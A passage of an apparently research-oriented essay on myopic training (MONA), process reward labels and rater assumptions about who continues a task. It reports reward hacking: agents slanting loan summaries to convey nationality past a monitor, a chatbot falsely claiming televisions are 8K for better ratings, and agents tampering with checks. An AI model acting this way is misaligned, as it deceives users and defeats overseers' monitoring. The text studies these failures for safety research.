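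A second problem arises when an agent optimizes the sum of its step scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that rewarding the advantages of any policy μ leaves the best policy unchanged. By the lemma that Ross and Bagnell used, those advantages add up to the difference between the agent's result and μ's. Since μ's result is fixed, maximizing that difference also maximizes the agent's result.

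Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes summed Q-values scores below the optimal policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. Summing Q-values can reward an agent repeatedly for the same chance of success. Restating the problem five times, with a Q-value of 0.95 each time, would earn 4.75, more than a correct solution in three steps could. Myopic training avoids this second problem, but MONA also samples actions, so the first problem could still occur.

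The prover's strength can still matter even if any policy's advantages lead to the same best agent. The theorem assumes that the training algorithm gets close to the best policy for the scores it receives, and the theorem's guarantee weakens as errors in those scores grow. A very strong or very weak prover gives such small advantages that even slight errors can outweigh them.

### Tasks the agent has never solved

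Progress scores should be most useful when an agent never reaches a correct answer, since outcome rewards then give it nothing to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The model had to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The graph had ten branches, each ten nodes long, and the model never succeeded.

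A best-of-4 prover built from the same model never solved it either, so every step had an advantage of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then built best-of-4 provers from two better models, which solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs in single attempts. The provers gave nonzero advantages to about 50% and 60% of steps, respectively. The agent still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

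Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were poorly aligned with the agent. The corrected calculation above supports a version of this explanation. If the agent fails after every step, its own advantages are all zero, and so is the immediate improvement from an update. The prover can still teach the agent good early steps, but the agent's success rate won't rise until it has also learned the remaining steps.

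The provers may also have been too strong. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every graph, best-of-4 would raise a 65% success rate to about 98% and an 85% rate to almost 100%. A nonzero advantage also doesn't always mean real contrast. If a continuation succeeds 85% of the time both before and after a step, two averages of three attempts each will still differ by chance about half the time.

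Changing the training data worked where the step scores had failed. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes and kept ordinary outcome rewards, the agent learned to solve the large graphs. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, were too easy to help on their own. A mixture of all four kinds also worked, so a designer doesn't need to know the right difficulty in advance.

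The experiment used one artificial task and one small model, and the researchers wrote their own version of the progress-reward method. The method did work on a much easier graph that the agent could already solve about 20% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the Gemma results, but it suggests that a separate prover can't replace some initial success.

### Which model should complete a partial solution

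Researchers face a similar choice when they train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Human labels are expensive, so many teams have a language model, called a completer, finish the solution several times from each step. They commonly label a step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

This rule is best-of-K in another form. With eight completions, a step that leads to success only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. A more capable completer raises that chance because it can repair mistakes.

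In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example about two square numbers that differ by 133. A partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this step to a wrong answer, but a strong one corrects the factors and reaches the right answer, so the faulty step looks correct.

A weak completer makes the opposite mistake when it fails after a correct step. In a small test on 50 problems, labels from a 7B completer agreed with human labels 78.2% of the time, and labels from a 72B completer 83.4% of the time. Keeping only the steps on which the two completers agreed raised agreement with the human labels to 94.1%. That figure excludes the disputed steps, where the choice of completer matters most. If the two completers were the agent and a human, a similar filter would probably discard the pipeline scaffold.

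*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison and found that larger models did not reliably produce better labels. It scored labels by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false detections. A 1.5B model specialized in math scored 0.698, while a general 32B model scored 0.549. Specialization may explain much of that difference, but among the general models, going from 14B to 32B did not improve the score either. When another model filtered out successes that depended on correcting the step in question, the 32B completer's score rose to 0.680.

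*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the completer's ability by dividing its success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. A weak completer whose success rate falls from 25% to 20% and a strong one whose rate falls from 80% to 64% therefore both give the step a score of 0.8. With this and other corrections, a process reward model trained on labels from a 1.5B completer found errors about as well as one trained on human labels (F1 scores of 56.8 and 56.5 out of 100).

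The correction works better for labeling correctness than for forecasting value. If a completer solves a problem 10% of the time from the start, a step that leaves its chances at 10% and a step that raises them to 30% both score 1, so the score doesn't distinguish them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success. If the next actor will certainly repair a wrong step, a high score for that step is a labeling error in a process reward model but may be right in a value model. These studies show how much the completer affects the scores, but they can't settle which completer an overseer should imagine, because MONA's approval is a forecast of usefulness.

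Not all researchers use separate provers. *ProbePO* (2026) has the agent itself continue from selected points in a solution and uses the results to shift credit among the solution's parts, while keeping the average credit for the whole solution unchanged. This can distinguish an early mistake from the later step that repairs it, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do.

### Informative forecasts can still be unsafe

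All this evidence is about how informative a forecast is, with success measured by accuracy. The methods run continuations and learn from the results, which has a safety drawback discussed in the next section. The reinforcement learning methods also keep the outcome reward, so their agents can still learn from final answers if a prover gives every step the same score. In that case, a MONA agent would have no guidance about the future.

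A more informative continuation can still favor the same unsafe step. In the pipeline example, best-of-4 raises the current agent's chances above 99% after either the plain script or the scaffold, but they remain higher after the scaffold.

Best-of-K can also magnify the effect of a rare hack, because it keeps any attempt that passes the checks. Suppose that after some step the agent can pass only by tampering with the checks, and that it succeeds in 5% of attempts. The step's value is 0.05 if the agent continues once, but 0.81 under best-of-32. An overseer who assumed best-of-32 would strongly encourage the step, even though the agent could rarely exploit it.

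A human continuation can also offer less protection if the overseer assumes the human is too capable. If the overseer imagines a human with 32 independent attempts at the pipeline, the plain script and the scaffold both score above 0.999, and the script's lead of 0.50 almost disappears. To keep the agent's work usable by people, the overseer has to assume a person who would sometimes fail to finish it.

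## Predicting the continuation or running it

The math experiments measured a step's value by having a model finish the solution from that step, often several times. In MONA, an overseer is supposed to predict the value instead. Even with the same continuation policy μ, the two methods can train the agent to do different things.

The average reward from many rollouts of μ approaches Q^μ(s,a), while the overseer's prediction equals Q^μ(s,a) + e(s,a). The error e(s,a) includes the effect of any trick the overseer overlooks, so an action gets credit for the trick only when rollouts are used.

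In the causal diagram behind Theorem 3.1, no path leads from later events to a predicted score. When the overseer runs the continuation instead of predicting it, the score depends on what happens in the run, so the agent can gain by influencing whoever acts in it.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Construction | Who continues | What the agent can gain by influencing |
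|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task | Overseer | The overseer's belief that the step would help them |
| 2. The overseer predicts the action's value | Agent | The overseer's belief about what the agent could do next |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a market, makes either forecast | Overseer or agent | The predictor's forecast, which may include hacks the overseer can't see |
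| 4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | Overseer | The overseer's later actions |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Agent | Anything in the simulation, including its own later actions |
| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality and the overseer scores the result | Agent | Anything that affects the real result |

With a perfect simulator, construction 5 gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. A real simulator leaves things out, and the agent cannot learn to exploit what is missing. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but point out that one could just as well use ordinary training inside the simulator.

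The ranking combines two choices, who continues and whether anyone runs the continuation, so it can't hold for every hack. In the pipeline example, an accurate market that forecasts the current agent's measured success values the scaffold at 0.85, but a human who tries to finish the pipeline from the scaffold succeeds only 20% of the time. For this hack, running a human continuation (construction 4) is therefore safer than relying on the market's forecast (construction 3).

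Heath treats the ranking as a conjecture that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on outcomes. The experiments in Camera Dropbox covered exact, distorted and learned approval, but constructions 4 and 5 were left for future work. The most direct evidence about running a continuation comes from the loan task in the original MONA experiments.

### The loan application experiment

In this task, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a synthetic application for a $5,000 loan and summarizes the factors relevant to the decision. In the second step, it sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application.

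Each application gives the applicant's age, gender, income, expenses, education, occupation and nationality. Farquhar and colleagues first labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. The final label therefore always matches nationality but matches the income rule 70% of the time.

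The agent earns 1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it does not. Without nationality, it can do no better than follow cash flow, for an expected reward of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that follows nationality can earn a reward of 1, but the researchers prefer the fairer agent that earns 0.4. They deliberately made the measured reward differ from the intended reward.

A frozen Gemini model monitors the summaries, rating each from 0 to 10 on how much it discusses or alludes to nationality. The agent loses 1 point for a rating of 10. In ordinary training, the reward for the decision also reinforces the summary that led to it. In MONA, only the monitor's score trains the summary.

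The researchers trained five agents with each method. Both kinds of agent kept the average penalty below 0.002. The MONA agents earned about 0.4 for their decisions, while the ordinary agents earned more than an agent can earn without using nationality.

To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the original label. The reward of an agent that relied entirely on nationality would fall from 1 to −1, while that of an agent that ignored it would stay the same. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, and the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

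The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same facts more negatively or with more doubt for English applicants. This is hard to spot in a single summary, because each statement can look like reasonable caution, but it becomes clear when comparing summaries of two applications that differ only in nationality.

The monitor did not cause this behavior. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before their training, which limited what it tried. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, found something similar in a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned to approve loans according to simple biases, such as accepting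 every Canadian applicant, but rarely gave nationality or gender as a reason.

The monitor rarely imposed a penalty, so it gave almost every summary the same score. The MONA agent therefore had little guidance on how to write summaries. As in the programming task, the experiment provides little evidence about how well an overseer can predict which first steps will be useful.

### Running a frozen model

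Farquhar and colleagues then tried a different approval for the summary. A second model read it and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the summary's score. Although training was still myopic and the second model was frozen, the agents quickly learned to hack. They conveyed nationality through the tone of their summaries, and the tone swayed the frozen model. The same test showed that nationality was again driving the agents' decisions.

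Freezing the model removes the incentive to develop a private code. In ordinary training, an agent can develop one because it learns to write the code and to read it at the same time. The frozen model learns nothing, so a code it cannot already read is useless. But the frozen model also has fixed tendencies, such as treating a doubtful tone as a reason to reject, and training can easily find wording that triggers them because they never change.

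The same thing can happen with a human continuation. In an example with invented numbers, a loan officer intends to decide by cash flow and doesn't expect the tone of a summary to matter, so the officer predicts a reward of 0.40 whether the summary is neutral or slanted. Cash flow and the label disagree in 30% of applications, and the slant actually changes the officer's mind in one-sixth of those. The officer then matches 75% of labels instead of 70%, and the reward rises to 0.50. Running the continuation would therefore train the agent to slant its summaries, while using the officer's prediction would not, even though the same officer continues in both cases.

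A prediction loses this advantage if the predictor notices the slant and credits it, as the traders in a prediction market might.

The learned decision advantage is the share of the agent's reward that disappears when a frozen model decides from the agent's summaries. It helps distinguish exploiting a frozen model from coordinating with one's later self. The advantage was low early in ordinary training, so freezing the decision maker would not have prevented the first hack. As it rose later, the frozen model's decisions became somewhat worse. Only this later coordination depends on the decision maker learning along with the writer of the summaries.

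The MONA agent earned 0.4, so a value of about 50% means the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the same summaries, matching 60% of labels instead of 70%. The nationality test shows that the MONA agent's advantage came from better decisions, not from a code.

### Why decoupled approval does not help here

Farquhar and colleagues say their frozen-model method is conceptually related to decoupled approval, in which Uesato and colleagues collect feedback on an action drawn independently of the one the agent takes. Decoupled approval's protection against tampering assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of whichever action the overseer is judging.

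Let k be the action that the overseer scores. The tampering then contributes, on average,

E[c · ∇log π(k|s)] = E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)] = 0

The first equality holds because k is independent of the action that caused the tampering. The second holds because the directions ∇log π average to zero over the policy's actions.

Suppose working deserves a score of 1, pressing a button deserves 0, and pressing it adds 10 to the next score. If the overseer scores the action the agent carried out, working gets 1 and pressing gets 10. If the agent presses the button 20% of the time and the overseer scores an independent action, the button adds an average of 2 to both scores. Working then gets 3 and pressing gets 2, so training favors working.

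A slanted loan summary violates the assumption because it raises its own score by swaying the frozen model, but does not raise the score of a neutral summary. Drawing a second summary independently would not help, because the run has to start from the summary being scored. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering fall outside their assumption.

### Incremental steering

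Caleb Biddulph, who designed and ran the grid-world experiments for MONA, has proposed a method called incremental steering that runs a frozen model. A strong model in training writes one step of its reasoning, and then a weaker, trusted model, which training does not update, finishes the task. The final result determines the reward for that step. The method is meant to keep the strong model's written reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects what leads to the answer. A step written in a private code would get no reward because the weaker model could not use it.

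If F is the frozen model, each step's reward estimates Q^F(s,a). The guarantee for a human continuation therefore also applies to F. If the scores are exact and the strong model takes the best action at every step, it does at least as well as F on the final measure. Methods that use provers also run another model from each step, but they keep the ordinary outcome reward, whereas incremental steering rewards a step only for what F achieves from it.

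Biddulph sees an advantage over MONA in scoring a step by its real results instead of by the weaker model's evaluation of it. A step that the weaker model would underrate can still earn a high reward if it helps. Biddulph also warns that the method needs more samples and that the strong model may manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack.

Comparing steps by running their continuations can take many samples. Suppose one step leads to success 50% of the time and another 60%. The overseer needs about 200 runs from each step for the difference to be twice its standard error. Training can average over many similar tasks, so it doesn't need 200 runs for every sentence, but a single prediction takes much less compute than repeated runs.

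Another participant in the discussion thought incremental steering would make hacks easier to detect but doubted it would reduce them as MONA does. Unless the frozen model rejects bad subgoals very reliably, the strong model will spend part of its reasoning steering toward them. Once the strong model works alone, it can easily steer itself the rest of the way.

This objection is serious because small effects can add up. Suppose a suggestive step raises the frozen model's chance of completing a profitable hack by 5 percentage points. Training reinforces that step, then another that adds 5 more points from the new situation. Ten such steps could raise the chance by 50 points.

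The loan experiment supports the objection, since its frozen model had no reason to cooperate with the agent and was still easy to sway. A model that can be trusted not to plan a hack may still fail to resist one. The experiment also suggests that detection has limits, because a monitor that read the slanted summaries one at a time found nothing wrong, even though they were in plain English.

### Letting the overseer watch the run

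An overseer can also let the agent finish the task, watch what happens, and then score each step separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia". Later rewards still don't automatically reinforce earlier steps, but the overseer knows about those rewards when scoring the steps.

Ngo used the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, a reward for a good reply also reinforces sending the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email itself, which is much easier after reading the reply.

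Shah argued that a fair comparison should give the overseer the same information in both kinds of training. If designers would wait until the end of a run before giving rewards, they could also wait before giving approval. Ngo agreed that this would make myopic training more competitive, but thought it would make the overseer easier to manipulate.

The effect of semi-myopia on incentives depends on how the overseer uses the run. In the pipeline example, an overseer who scores the scaffold 1 if the pipeline passes its checks and 0 otherwise gives it an average of 0.85. This is construction 6, and the hack comes back. An overseer who instead inspects the finished pipeline may find that awkward records are missing and mark the scaffold down, which they could not have done in advance. But the agent would then gain from any early step that later makes the missing records harder to find.

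MONA rules out semi-myopia to avoid that incentive. Less hindsight seems safer. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. An overseer who mistakenly approves a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking link would then see the mistake at once. This adds little risk, because a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the immediate state. Showing the overseer everything up to the completed booking would bring the agent's later actions into the score.

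### The case for simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking people to predict itself leads to reward hacking. The paper studies chatbots that advise customers, and its main example is an online shop. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to guess how well the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In one example, a customer wants an 8K television, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely says that two of the three available are 8K, when none of them is.

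Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator an outcome first. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, then simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the chatbot knowing that result. The two kinds of rating can be written as

- immediate: expected benefit, given what the customer believes about the product
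- hindsight: expected benefit, given what the world model predicts about the product

Although the chatbot can change the customer's beliefs, it can't change the world model's predictions about the product if the world model never receives the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues conclude that even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to distort those predictions.

They trained two small Llama models as chatbots on 10,000 comparisons and used a larger Llama model as both the evaluator and the world model. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. Trained on immediate ratings, one of the chatbots scored −0.71, so its simulated customers would have been better off buying nothing. Trained with simulated hindsight,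 it scored 0.18. It still scored 0.12 when its own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues also tested trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
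| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | **3.71** | **0.43** | **23%** |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so an overseer who relied on them could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. MONA would not fix this, because under Theorem 3.1 an agent can still gain by impressing the overseer, and these customers were easily impressed.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses single-step hacks, in which one misleading answer earns a high rating, while MONA addresses hacks that need several steps. They cite their frozen-model experiment as an example of how hindsight can fail. For future superhuman systems, they think overseers will be safer if they keep predicting the continuation and use other methods against single-step hacks, such as better tools for checking answers.

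The two experiments are easier to reconcile than the two recommendations. Seeing the outcome helps in the shop because the outcome is a good measure of what the customer wants and the immediate rating is a bad one. It hurts in the loan task, where the outcome is a bad measure because it rewards decisions based on nationality.

The simulations also differ in how much the agent can influence them. A television's resolution doesn't depend on anything the chatbot writes, so the world model can ignore the conversation when it simulates the result. The chatbot can still steer what the customer buys, but it gains from this only if the product turns out to be suitable. In the loan task, the frozen model has to read the agent's summary because it has no other information. In most long tasks, whoever continues has to work with what the agent has produced, so a simulation can't exclude the agent's influence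 as easily. Liang and colleagues expect complex processes with many stages to need more adaptive simulations than theirs.

Hindsight isn't strictly necessary in the shop example, either. The chatbot had a table of every product's features, which the customer could not see. An overseer with the same table could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before the customer bought a television. When such a table exists, the overseer can use it to make a better-informed prediction and correct misleading advice without running the continuation. When the facts emerge only as the work goes on, the overseer has to choose between predicting with less information and running a continuation that the agent can influence.

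## What human raters assume when nothing is stated

Raters asked a question such as "How good was this step?" have to make their own assumption about who will act next. In one line of research, they seem to judge the step against what the agent usually does, and in another, against the best that anyone could do.

### Training a virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a longer route around them than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest route around them.

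After every step, participants gave feedback from −50 to 50 on a slider labeled with punishments, such as a mild electric shock, and rewards, such as treats. The dog made three trips, and the researchers had programmed every move in advance. On the first two trips the dog behaved as described, but on the third it always took the alright dog's route. Every participant therefore rated the same first step on that trip, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

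| Earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step tended to earn praise after bad behavior and punishment otherwise. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage under the agent's current policy, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is a good model of such feedback. The same detour is an improvement for a dog that usually tramples the green squares but worse than usual for a dog that knows the shortest route. Under this model, praise should also fade as the agent adopts a good action, because V^π rises toward Q^π. The researchers' algorithm based on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), weights each action in the policy gradient update by a person's feedback. They used it to teach a robot five behaviors.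 But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback is an advantage.

The feedback in the dog study only partly matches the advantage. For a dog that always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet the raters who watched this dog gave the harshest feedback on average. They had already seen it take the detour twice, so they may have been harsh because it seemed not to learn.

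The study also does not show that participants expected the dog to keep following its current policy. The policy π appears twice in the advantage. In Q^π it determines the actions after the step, and in V^π it sets the baseline for comparison. Someone who imagined a perfect dog finishing the trip, but compared the step with the real dog's habits, would also praise the detour after bad behavior and punish it after good behavior. A dog that stayed as bad as before might have walked through the green squares after starting the detour, so the praise is a hint that participants expected it to do better.

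The study therefore gives good evidence about the baseline but little about the continuation. The continuation matters more to an overseer, because the baseline doesn't affect how the actions in a situation rank.

### Preferences that reflect regret

Raters often compare two segments, which are short stretches of behavior, instead of scoring single steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two explanations of how people choose. The usual assumption is that they prefer the segment with more reward in it:

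P(prefer segment 1) = logistic(summed reward of 1 − summed reward of 2)

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability, with a difference of 0 giving 50% and a large positive difference giving nearly 100%. This model includes no continuation. It ranks a car about to hit a wall at high speed above one that has just escaped the same crash with a scrape, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far.

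The alternative is regret, which measures how far each action in a segment falls short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a)

P(prefer segment 1) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

If chance plays no part in the task, regret simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

The term V*(end) is the value of the segment's last situation if an ideal actor takes over there. It is very low for the car about to crash, so the car with the scrape scores higher under this model.

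Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for most moves. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured each model's prediction error as a loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
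|---|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | **0.57** | **57%** |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicts people's preferences better, but neither model predicts them well. In a further test on pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, so they were looking beyond the end of the segment.

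The raters were not necessarily imagining an ideal driver, since a competent one would also benefit from a better position. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that adds a segment's reward to the future reward the rater expects, whether or not that expectation is correct.

The two studies also gave raters different information. Participants in the dog study knew how their dog usually behaved. Those in the van study had driven the van while learning the game, so they may have imagined themselves driving. Perhaps raters assume the behavior of whichever actor they know best. That would be consistent with both results, but neither study tests it.

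### Recording who produced each segment

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that Q* treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. They replace it with the Q-value of the policy π that did produce the segment:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)]

Both papers use the word "regret", but the first assumes an ideal continuation and the second assumes the same agent continues. In the pipeline example, V* is 0.98, the ideal actor's chance of success after the best step. The two definitions then rank the steps in opposite orders.

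| Step | Regret if an ideal actor continues | Regret if the current agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| A: plain script | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| B: compact scaffold | 0.10 | **0.13** |
| C: ambitious rewrite | **0.00** | 0.58 |

Cho and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm needs a label for the policy that produced each segment. Without labels, if one comparison favors the rewrite and another favors the scaffold, the algorithm may attribute the contradiction to randomness in the environment rather than to two different agents having done the work.

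They tested this on six simulated robot tasks, using mixed data from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. With one comparison per segment, their method succeeded 66% of the time on average. A similar method without policy labels, which scores actions by the optimal advantage, averaged 40%. On less varied data, the two methods averaged 72% and 51%. A third method, which first learns a reward function, averaged 58% on the mixed data and did better than the policy-label method on three of the six tasks.

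When the researchers replaced the true labels with a guess that each policy would always repeat the actions it took, performance fell slightly on the less varied data and much more on the mixture. The comparisons came from a trained model that estimated regret, not from people, so the experiment can't show that people judge segments this way. It does show what an algorithm can lose by ignoring where a segment came from.

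An overseer who rates single steps would need two labels, one for the version of the agent that took the step and one for the actor they expected to continue, because the second can't be inferred from the first.

### Adding up judgments as if they were rewards

Ordinary reward learning fits a reward function to human judgments and then trains an agent to maximize the sum of those rewards. If the raters' judgment of each step already includes the value they expect from later steps, the agent can be rewarded repeatedly for the same expected value, for example by restating a math problem again and again.

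Suppose the pipeline agent can sort its records, scramble them again, or submit the pipeline and end the task. It succeeds 70% of the time if it submits with sorted records and 60% of the time with unsorted ones. At present it always submits what it has, and raters assume that it will continue to do so. (These numbers are invented too.)

| What the rating measures | Sort | Scramble | Total for one loop |
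|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the step | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Advantage over the current policy | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| The same advantage, with every score 0.02 too high | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.04 |

If training adds up the ratings in the first row, submitting sorted records earns 0.70 once, while sorting and scrambling them earns 1.30 every loop, so the agent learns never to submit. Exact advantages remove this incentive because they sum to zero around the loop, but an error of 0.02 is enough to restore it.

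*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of error is easy to make. Exact optimal advantages are safe to add up, as Jia and colleagues proved for the advantages of any policy. But you can't tell from comparing equally long segments that all the scores are slightly too high, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which segment has the higher total.

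In 1,080 runs with simulated raters, the researchers compared an agent that maximized the sum of its learned scores with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each situation. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task ended under the best policy and whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total. The summing agent can earn more by never finishing if a loop is positive, and by finishing when it should keep going if every loop is negative. Including steps in the data that show a finished task earning nothing more reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

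Treating value as reward can do more damage than treating the optimal advantage as reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyze an agent that spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. After a successful attempt, the agent passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal state with reward M, and returns to the common state.

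If ε is 1% and M is 100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the raters know that the intermediate state leads to the goal, so they give it a score of 5 instead of −1. A round trip then appears to earn about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward has this effect when M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that if raters choose between single steps by value, the reward function learned by the standard method is actually the value function plus a constant.

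They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

MONA never adds up scores from different steps, so a myopic agent given the scores in any row of the pipeline table sorts unsorted records and submits sorted ones. The ratings become dangerous if designers later reuse them as rewards in ordinary training, which adds them up. Even without summing, an agent can put off finishing if raters assume an idealized continuation, just as it could put off inspecting the converted records. If delay carries no penalty, scrambling sorted records scores the same 0.70 as submitting them, because an ideal actor would sort them again.

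### Naming the continuation in the question

Since raters may fill in different actors, the question should name one. An overseer could ask about a pipeline step in three ways:

- Agent: "The agent that took this step will finish the pipeline alone, working as it does now. How likely is the finished pipeline to do what its owners want, from 0 to 100%?"
- Human: "An engineer who is new to this project will finish the pipeline without the agent's help. How likely is the finished pipeline to do what its owners want, from 0 to 100%?"
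- Idealized actor: "An engineer who makes no mistakes and wants what the owners want will finish the pipeline without the agent's help. How likely is the finished pipeline to do what its owners want, from 0 to 100%?"

The two versions differ only in their first sentence, so a difference between the answers should come from the continuation. The second sentence specifies intended success because raters might otherwise predict whether the pipeline will pass its checks. It also calls for a probability, which should discourage raters from grading a weak agent generously for improving. Raters who answer the first version need to see examples of the agent's recent work, and those who answer the second need to know what the engineer can do.

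Raters may not follow such instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried changing the question in the van game, with nine or ten people per group. The control groups answered "Which path do you prefer?" In one version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could lead to a bad outcome.

| Game | Question | Intended basis for choosing | Shift from the control group |
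|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Summed reward | Small but significant |
| No chance | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| Random tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| Random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Reward plus improvement in position, including luck | Not significant, but a significant shift toward regret |

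Only one of the four questions significantly shifted people in the intended direction, and another shifted them in an unintended direction. A modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. Teaching people to calculate summed reward or regret worked better, with significant shifts toward both. When people then had to apply the lesson to a different game, it still worked for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because learning both regret and a new game tired them out. The control groups' choices were already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

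None of these questions specified who would act next, so the experiments don't test the three versions above. A direct test would show the same steps to three groups of raters and give each group a different version. The scaffold should score lower when a human continues than when the agent does, while the plain script should score about the same in both cases. Asking raters afterward who they pictured finishing the work would identify those who ignored the instruction.

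## Forecasts that change as the agent is retrained

When a rater forecasts the result if the agent finishes the pipeline "working as it does now", the forecast can go out of date, because training uses it to change the agent, which may then work differently. A forecast about a particular human or an ideal actor doesn't go out of date this way. It may be wrong, and the overseer may later correct it, but training the agent doesn't change the actor it describes.

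### How old labels mislead

Suppose the pipeline agent gets better at large rewrites, perhaps through practice on other projects. Its chance of success after step C rises from 0.40 to 0.90, while its chances after the other two steps stay the same.

| Step | A human continues | An ideal actor continues | The agent continues, before | The agent continues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain script | **0.70** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
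| B: compact scaffold | 0.20 | 0.88 | **0.85** | 0.85 |
| C: ambitious rewrite | 0.30 | **0.98** | 0.40 | **0.90** |

The old labels now rank step C last, although it has the highest measured success. If the agent picks each step equally often, the old forecasts give C an advantage of −0.27, while accurate ones would give it +0.07. Training on the old labels therefore pushes the agent away from C more than from any other step. Ordinary training would correct this, because successful rewrites would reinforce C. In MONA, later rewards don't reach C, so its label stays wrong until the overseer replaces it.

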